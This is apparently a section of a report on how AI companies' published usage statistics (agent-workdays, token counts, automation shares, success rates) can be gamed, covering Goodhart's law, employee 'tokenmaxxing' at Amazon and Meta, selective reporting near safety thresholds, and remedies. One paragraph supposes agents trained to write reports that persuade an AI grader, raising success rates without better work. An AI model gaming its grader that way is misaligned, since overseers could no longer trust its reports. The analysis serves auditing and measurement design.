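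## How the figures can be manipulated

There is a reasonable argument that usage figures are hard to manipulate, which would leave auditors with less to check. People usually game a measure by optimising for it. A developer that wants a higher benchmark score can train its model on similar problems until the score rises faster than the model's ability. But no developer has an obvious reason to train a model to raise the share of automated sessions or the number of agent-workdays. On this argument, usage figures are not distorted because they are a by-product of people doing their jobs.

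Anthropic similarly said that it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, and it attributed its eightfold rise in merged code to their use of AI.

Training probably affects some of the published figures. Companies train agents to work for longer without help, which raises running time as a side effect. Training could also affect success rates, because OpenAI and Anthropic both use a model to judge whether a session succeeded. If a company trains its agents to write reports that convince an AI grader, those reports may also convince the model that judges sessions, and the success rate would rise without any improvement in the work. Neither company has published evidence that would settle whether this happens.

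The argument's larger weakness is that people can optimise for a figure even if models don't. Employees decide how many agents to run, and managers may set targets for AI use. A company can also game the figures without changing the behaviour its logs record, by calculating ten figures and publishing the most impressive one.

The argument is strongest when nobody has a stake in the figures. In early 2025, hardly anyone cared about Anthropic's automation share. By late 2026, investors, journalists and legislators were reading such figures, so the older ones deserve more trust as far as manipulation is concerned.

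### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that pursuing a measure M can break its connection with a goal G. In the examples below, G is useful research and M is the number of tokens a researcher uses.

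- **Regressional.** The measure is the goal plus noise, so selecting for high M also selects for noise. If useful research and noise contribute equally to the variation in token use, a researcher who is two standard deviations above average in tokens will be only about 1.4 above average in research.
- **Extremal.** A relationship that holds in the ordinary range may fail at the extremes. Someone who goes from one million tokens a day to ten million has probably delegated more work. That says little about an employee at Meta who, according to Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, used 281 billion tokens in 30 days.
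- **Causal.** Raising M directly may do nothing for G. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spends the equivalent of his salary on tokens and is five to ten times as productive, and concluded that there should be no limit. But excellent engineers may use many tokens because they have many good ideas to try. A bigger token budget wouldn't give other people those ideas.
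- **Adversarial.** Other people respond to the measure for their own purposes. One form is the cobra effect, named after a possibly apocryphal bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. An employee who starts pointless agents to climb a ranking does much the same.

A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category. The criticism is fair here because the category covers both employees who mislead their managers and companies that mislead the public. Abolishing a ranking would deal with the employees but not the companies.

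The damage to expect depends on how wrong the measure can get. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of gaps between measure and goal, and that long tails, in which enormous gaps are not especially rare, favour a breakdown of the link between the two. Token counts look especially vulnerable because one person can waste an almost unlimited number of tokens, and at an AI company the waste can do harm by using processors that experiments need.

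### Padding agent-workdays

Agent-workdays are easy to inflate because they measure only running time. Suppose 100 researchers use 310 agent-workdays on a normal day, or 3.1 per researcher, the same ratio as OpenAI's in August. If every researcher runs one eight-hour job twice and keeps the better result, the total rises to 410 and the ratio to 4.1. The second run may be useful, but it is unlikely to add as much as the first.

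Idle agents can have an even larger effect. A session left open for 24 hours amounts to three agent-workdays. If the time an agent spends waiting for a reply counts, one forgotten session per researcher would raise the ratio from 3.1 to 6.1. OpenAI didn't specify in its September report whether it counts this time.

This can happen without bad intentions. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees with that much to read could easily fail to notice that two agents had done the same job.

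A company could also lower the ratio by leaving out subagents. If half of the 310 agent-workdays came from subagents, the ratio would fall to 1.55. Both ratios would be accurate under their own definitions.

Medians are harder to distort than totals. In a research organisation of 1,000 people, 50 enthusiasts who each run 20 extra agents for eight hours would add a full point to the ratio, but the median researcher's spending would hardly change. The rapid growth in the median OpenAI researcher's token spending is therefore better evidence of a broad change than the ratio of 3.1.

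### What each kind of manipulation costs

| Route | Main cost to the publisher | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which figures to publish, and when | almost none | critics have questioned the timing of one report |
| Changing a definition or classifier | staff time and a break in the series | changes have moved figures, with no sign of intent |
| Changing a product's default settings | engineering work, possibly lost customers | no known case |
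| Staff raising their own token counts | computing power | documented at Amazon and reported at Meta |

Selective publication is the easiest way to manipulate the figures and probably the hardest to detect. A company whose research runs 1.6 times as fast as before might make ten estimates of the speedup, each with an independent, normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 0.3. On average, the highest estimate would be about 2.06 and the lowest about 1.14. The company could tell investors that its research had doubled in speed, or tell a regulator that it had barely changed, and support either claim with an honest calculation. Chan and colleagues expect this kind of selection in evaluations of AI research ability, where companies have reason to share strong results for marketing and recruitment and may not report weak ones.

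A company could cheaply change its figures by changing the definitions its classifier uses. At Clio's cost of about $49 per 100,000 conversations, it could try ten versions of a classifier on a million conversations each for around $5,000 and keep the one whose results it liked best. Anthropic's change of classifier in 2025 moved its automation share by four percentage points, and choosing a classifier this way could have as large an effect.

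Product defaults affect both what users do and how the company counts it. Suppose 45% of sessions count as automation and 55% as augmentation, and the model often asks users a question before it starts. If a new default stops these questions and one in ten augmentation sessions becomes a simple handover, automation rises to 50.5%. The change could be expensive if it made the answers worse. Quartz reports that Anthropic projected revenue of $10.9 billion for the second quarter of 2026, so losing even 0.1% of that would have cost about $11 million. A company is unlikely to pay that much to make its usage figures look better. It is more likely to change a default because customers prefer it, and then the rise in automation reflects a real increase in delegation rather than manipulation.

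Padding agent hours would cost almost nothing if the agents were idle, but more if they were working. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI startup Mechanize, estimates in The Star's *More! More! More! Tech workers max out their AI use* (2026) that one agent running continuously uses about 700 million tokens a week. A week of continuous use equals 21 eight-hour workdays, so each agent-workday uses roughly 33 million tokens. At $5 per million, the lowest rate that Munis gives for Claude Opus 4.6, that costs about $167. Raising the ratio by one point in an organisation of 1,000 researchers would then cost $167,000 a day at list prices, although a developer pays less for its own models.

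### Employees who inflated their token counts

In 2026, many technology companies began to treat heavy token use as a sign of productivity, a practice that employees called "tokenmaxxing". The best-documented abuse is at Amazon. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) reports that some employees described colleagues using an internal tool, MeshClaw, to automate unnecessary activity and increase their token use. Several employees later admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated to climb the company's ranking, one of them after managers complained about the employee's low AI use. Amazon closed the ranking and said it had succeeded in encouraging people to use AI, but employees suspected that the company closed it because of cheating and wasteful spending.

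Amazon told its staff that token use wouldn't count in performance reviews. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that several employees believed managers were watching it anyway. This weakens Anthropic's argument about lines of code, because staff may try to raise a number their company doesn't reward if they think their managers care about it.

An employee at Meta built "Claudeonomics", which ranked employees by token use and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". Total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. If that covers all of the company's roughly 85,000 employees, the average was about 700 million each, and the top user consumed 400 times as much. Munis reports that some employees left agents working for hours to maximise their token counts. The ranking was taken down two days after The Information revealed it, and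 Meta said that the employee had decided to remove it.

OpenAI had a ranking too, and one of its engineers used 210 billion tokens in one week in March. An anonymous colleague told the New York Times (in an article republished by The Star) that such use didn't seem sustainable. That comment is about waste, and no report shows that employees of OpenAI or Anthropic padded the figures in their companies' research reports, though a ranking gives them a motive. The fall in requests for technical help at OpenAI suggests that agents were doing real work, because agents run only to use up tokens wouldn't have answered researchers' questions.

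Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, has defended rankings, saying they require very few resources and help people discover new ways of working. A manager looking for interesting experiments can find the heaviest users and ask what they are doing. Token counts still work for this purpose despite some cheating, because the conversation would soon expose it, but someone reading a published total can't question the users.

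Customers that inflate their token use could also distort the developers' public statistics. Because OpenAI selects its "frontier firms" by tokens per user, a customer that pays bonuses for token use could join the group without getting more done. OpenAI's figures would then exaggerate how far the leading firms had moved ahead, even though OpenAI hadn't manipulated them. By July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was reporting a backlash from employers whose AI costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity. If these employers respond by limiting tokens, the same statistics could fall while the amount of useful work stays the same.

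### Who benefits from high and low figures

AI companies have several reasons to publish high figures. Investors may pay more for a company that seems to be accelerating, and customers may buy more tokens if they believe the developer's own staff get a lot out of them. Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which includes its figures on merged code, in the same week in June that, according to Quartz, it confidentially filed to go public. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some observers wondered whether the company was also trying to create excitement before selling shares. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of using safety warnings to obtain regulation that would slow its rivals, an accusation Anthropic denied.

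The timing is weak evidence of a motive. Anthropic published usage data throughout the year, so some of it was likely to appear near the filing. Anthropic also warned in the report that the eightfold rise overstates productivity, which would be unusual in an advertisement. Still, many more people will have seen the number than the caveat, which benefits the company whether or not it planned this.

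Anthropic says it published the data to show that AI is already speeding up AI development, and that people outside AI companies should help decide what to do about it. OpenAI gives similar reasons for its September report, saying it wanted to inform the public, encourage other companies to disclose, and help the field agree on measurement standards. A company can believe these reasons and also have a commercial one, since the news is good for its valuation.

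Developers can also have a reason to avoid high readings, which can trigger restrictions on their work. On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, which under the company's safety framework meant moving it to more secure research environments. In the following week, the processors allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of the difference, so the total barely changed, but researchers lost much of their access to the model they presumably most wanted to work on. That reading concerned hacking rather than usage, but Anthropic's threshold of a doubling in the pace of progress creates a similar incentive to avoid high readings of research acceleration. Whether a public report says "less than two" or "roughly two" could affect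 whether that threshold is judged to have been met.

When AI alone is compared with people working with AI, either result can be unwelcome to the company. Chan and colleagues point out that if people working with AI do much better than AI alone, the company's claims about its agents look weaker. If AI alone does better, the public may worry about unemployment or loss of control. Readers therefore can't assume that every published figure is too high, and it makes more sense to consider which audience a figure was meant for.

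Readers can also exaggerate a figure even when the publisher does not. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 3.1 agent-workdays as more than three days of "research output" for every day of human work. OpenAI had reported the agents' running time, and had warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its activity measures.

### The "research intern" goal

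In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September, it announced that it had met this goal "according to our measurements". Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and announced the result itself.

In September, OpenAI defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition may be easier to satisfy than the earlier one. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the goal as an "autonomous" intern that could handle tasks of a few days. The September wording allows more supervision than many readers of the March article would have expected, although "autonomous" and "under human direction"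 aren't quite opposites, since real interns work independently on tasks that other people assign.

The definition also doesn't specify how many of the tasks the system must complete or how much help it may receive. A system that finished one three-day task in twenty, with a researcher correcting it every day, could arguably qualify. The detailed evidence in OpenAI's text is about shorter work, much of which still needed interventions, and the text gives no success rate for tasks lasting several days.

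Agents at OpenAI were plainly doing a great deal of research work by September, and a generous reading of "intern" fits what the company described, so the announcement wasn't necessarily false. But an outsider couldn't have said in advance which results would count as failure. OpenAI could avoid this problem with its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, by publishing the test now. The test would need to specify the kinds of task, the required success rate, how much help is allowed and who will do the grading.

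### Remedies

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, recommends "pre-gaming", which means imagining how someone could exploit a metric before adopting it. For agent-workdays, a few minutes of this would show that idle sessions, duplicate jobs and slow models could all inflate the count. The company could then exclude the time an agent spends waiting and report duplicate runs separately. Manheim also warns that rules dictating exactly how people must work can prevent them from finding better methods.

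Fixed definitions make it harder to pick a flattering one later, but products change and some definitions have to change with them. The usual solution is to run the old and new methods side by side for a while. If both cover month s, a later value from the new method converts to the old scale as

linked value = new value × (old value in month s / new value in month s).

Suppose a company switches from counting open sessions to counting only active time, and its ratio for June is 5 by the old method and 1 by the new one. If the new method gives 1.8 in October, multiplying by 5 converts that to 9 on the old scale, a rise of 80% since June. Without the overlap in June, readers would see a fall from 5 to 1.8. The conversion assumes that waiting takes up the same proportion of sessions in both months, so an overlap of several months is much safer than an overlap of one month. Anthropic provided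 this kind of overlap when it reran its August 2025 data with the previous classifier.

A publication schedule set in advance would remove most of a company's choice about timing. It would also let outsiders see when a report was missing. When Anthropic's dashboard still showed a June update in mid-November, they couldn't tell whether a report was late, cancelled or never planned. The schedule should also list the figures to be published, or a company could publish on time and leave out whatever had gone badly.

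Publishing several metrics helps only if they are hard to manipulate at the same time. Manheim gives the example of a school that adds tests in more subjects, which achieves nothing if students cheat on all of them. Tokens, agent hours and spending on agents have the same weakness, because running one pointless agent can raise all three. The table shows the likely effect of some simple tricks.

| Trick | Agent-workdays | Tokens | Number of experiments | Unaided success rate |
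|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave idle sessions open | up, if waiting counts | little change | no change | no change |
| Run every job twice | up | up | up, if the jobs are experiments | little change |
| Split one experiment into ten | little change | little change | up | may rise, since each part is easier |
| Delegate only easy tasks | probably down | probably down | little change | up |

Unaided success is useful to report alongside agent-workdays because the tricks that raise one mostly don't affect the other. OpenAI's November report makes such comparisons easier by grouping its measures into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs include lines of code changed, which are easy to pad, but also the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Running idle agents can't raise the index, and although training on problems similar to the test problems can, it wouldn't produce more experiments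 or more unaided work. To fake gains in all these measures, a company would have to manipulate several unrelated things at once.

Some of Manheim's other suggestions work better against employees than against the company publishing the figures. Keeping a metric secret stops staff from aiming at it, but the company always knows what it is measuring. Random selection is more promising. An outside group could pick a random week after the quarter ends, and the company would have to report detailed figures for that week. Staff and managers would have to keep up any pretence for the whole quarter, which would make it expensive to run agents just to pad the figures.

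Thresholds need particular care because companies may adjust their figures to stay just below them. Manheim cites Steven Shorrock's observation that when regulators limited airline crews' duty hours, airlines began to schedule crews as close to the limit as they could. A rule that takes effect when research acceleration reaches 2 could similarly lead many companies to report estimates just below it, such as 1.9. A company would gain less from any one small adjustment if requirements tightened gradually, for example at 1.5, 2 and 2.5.
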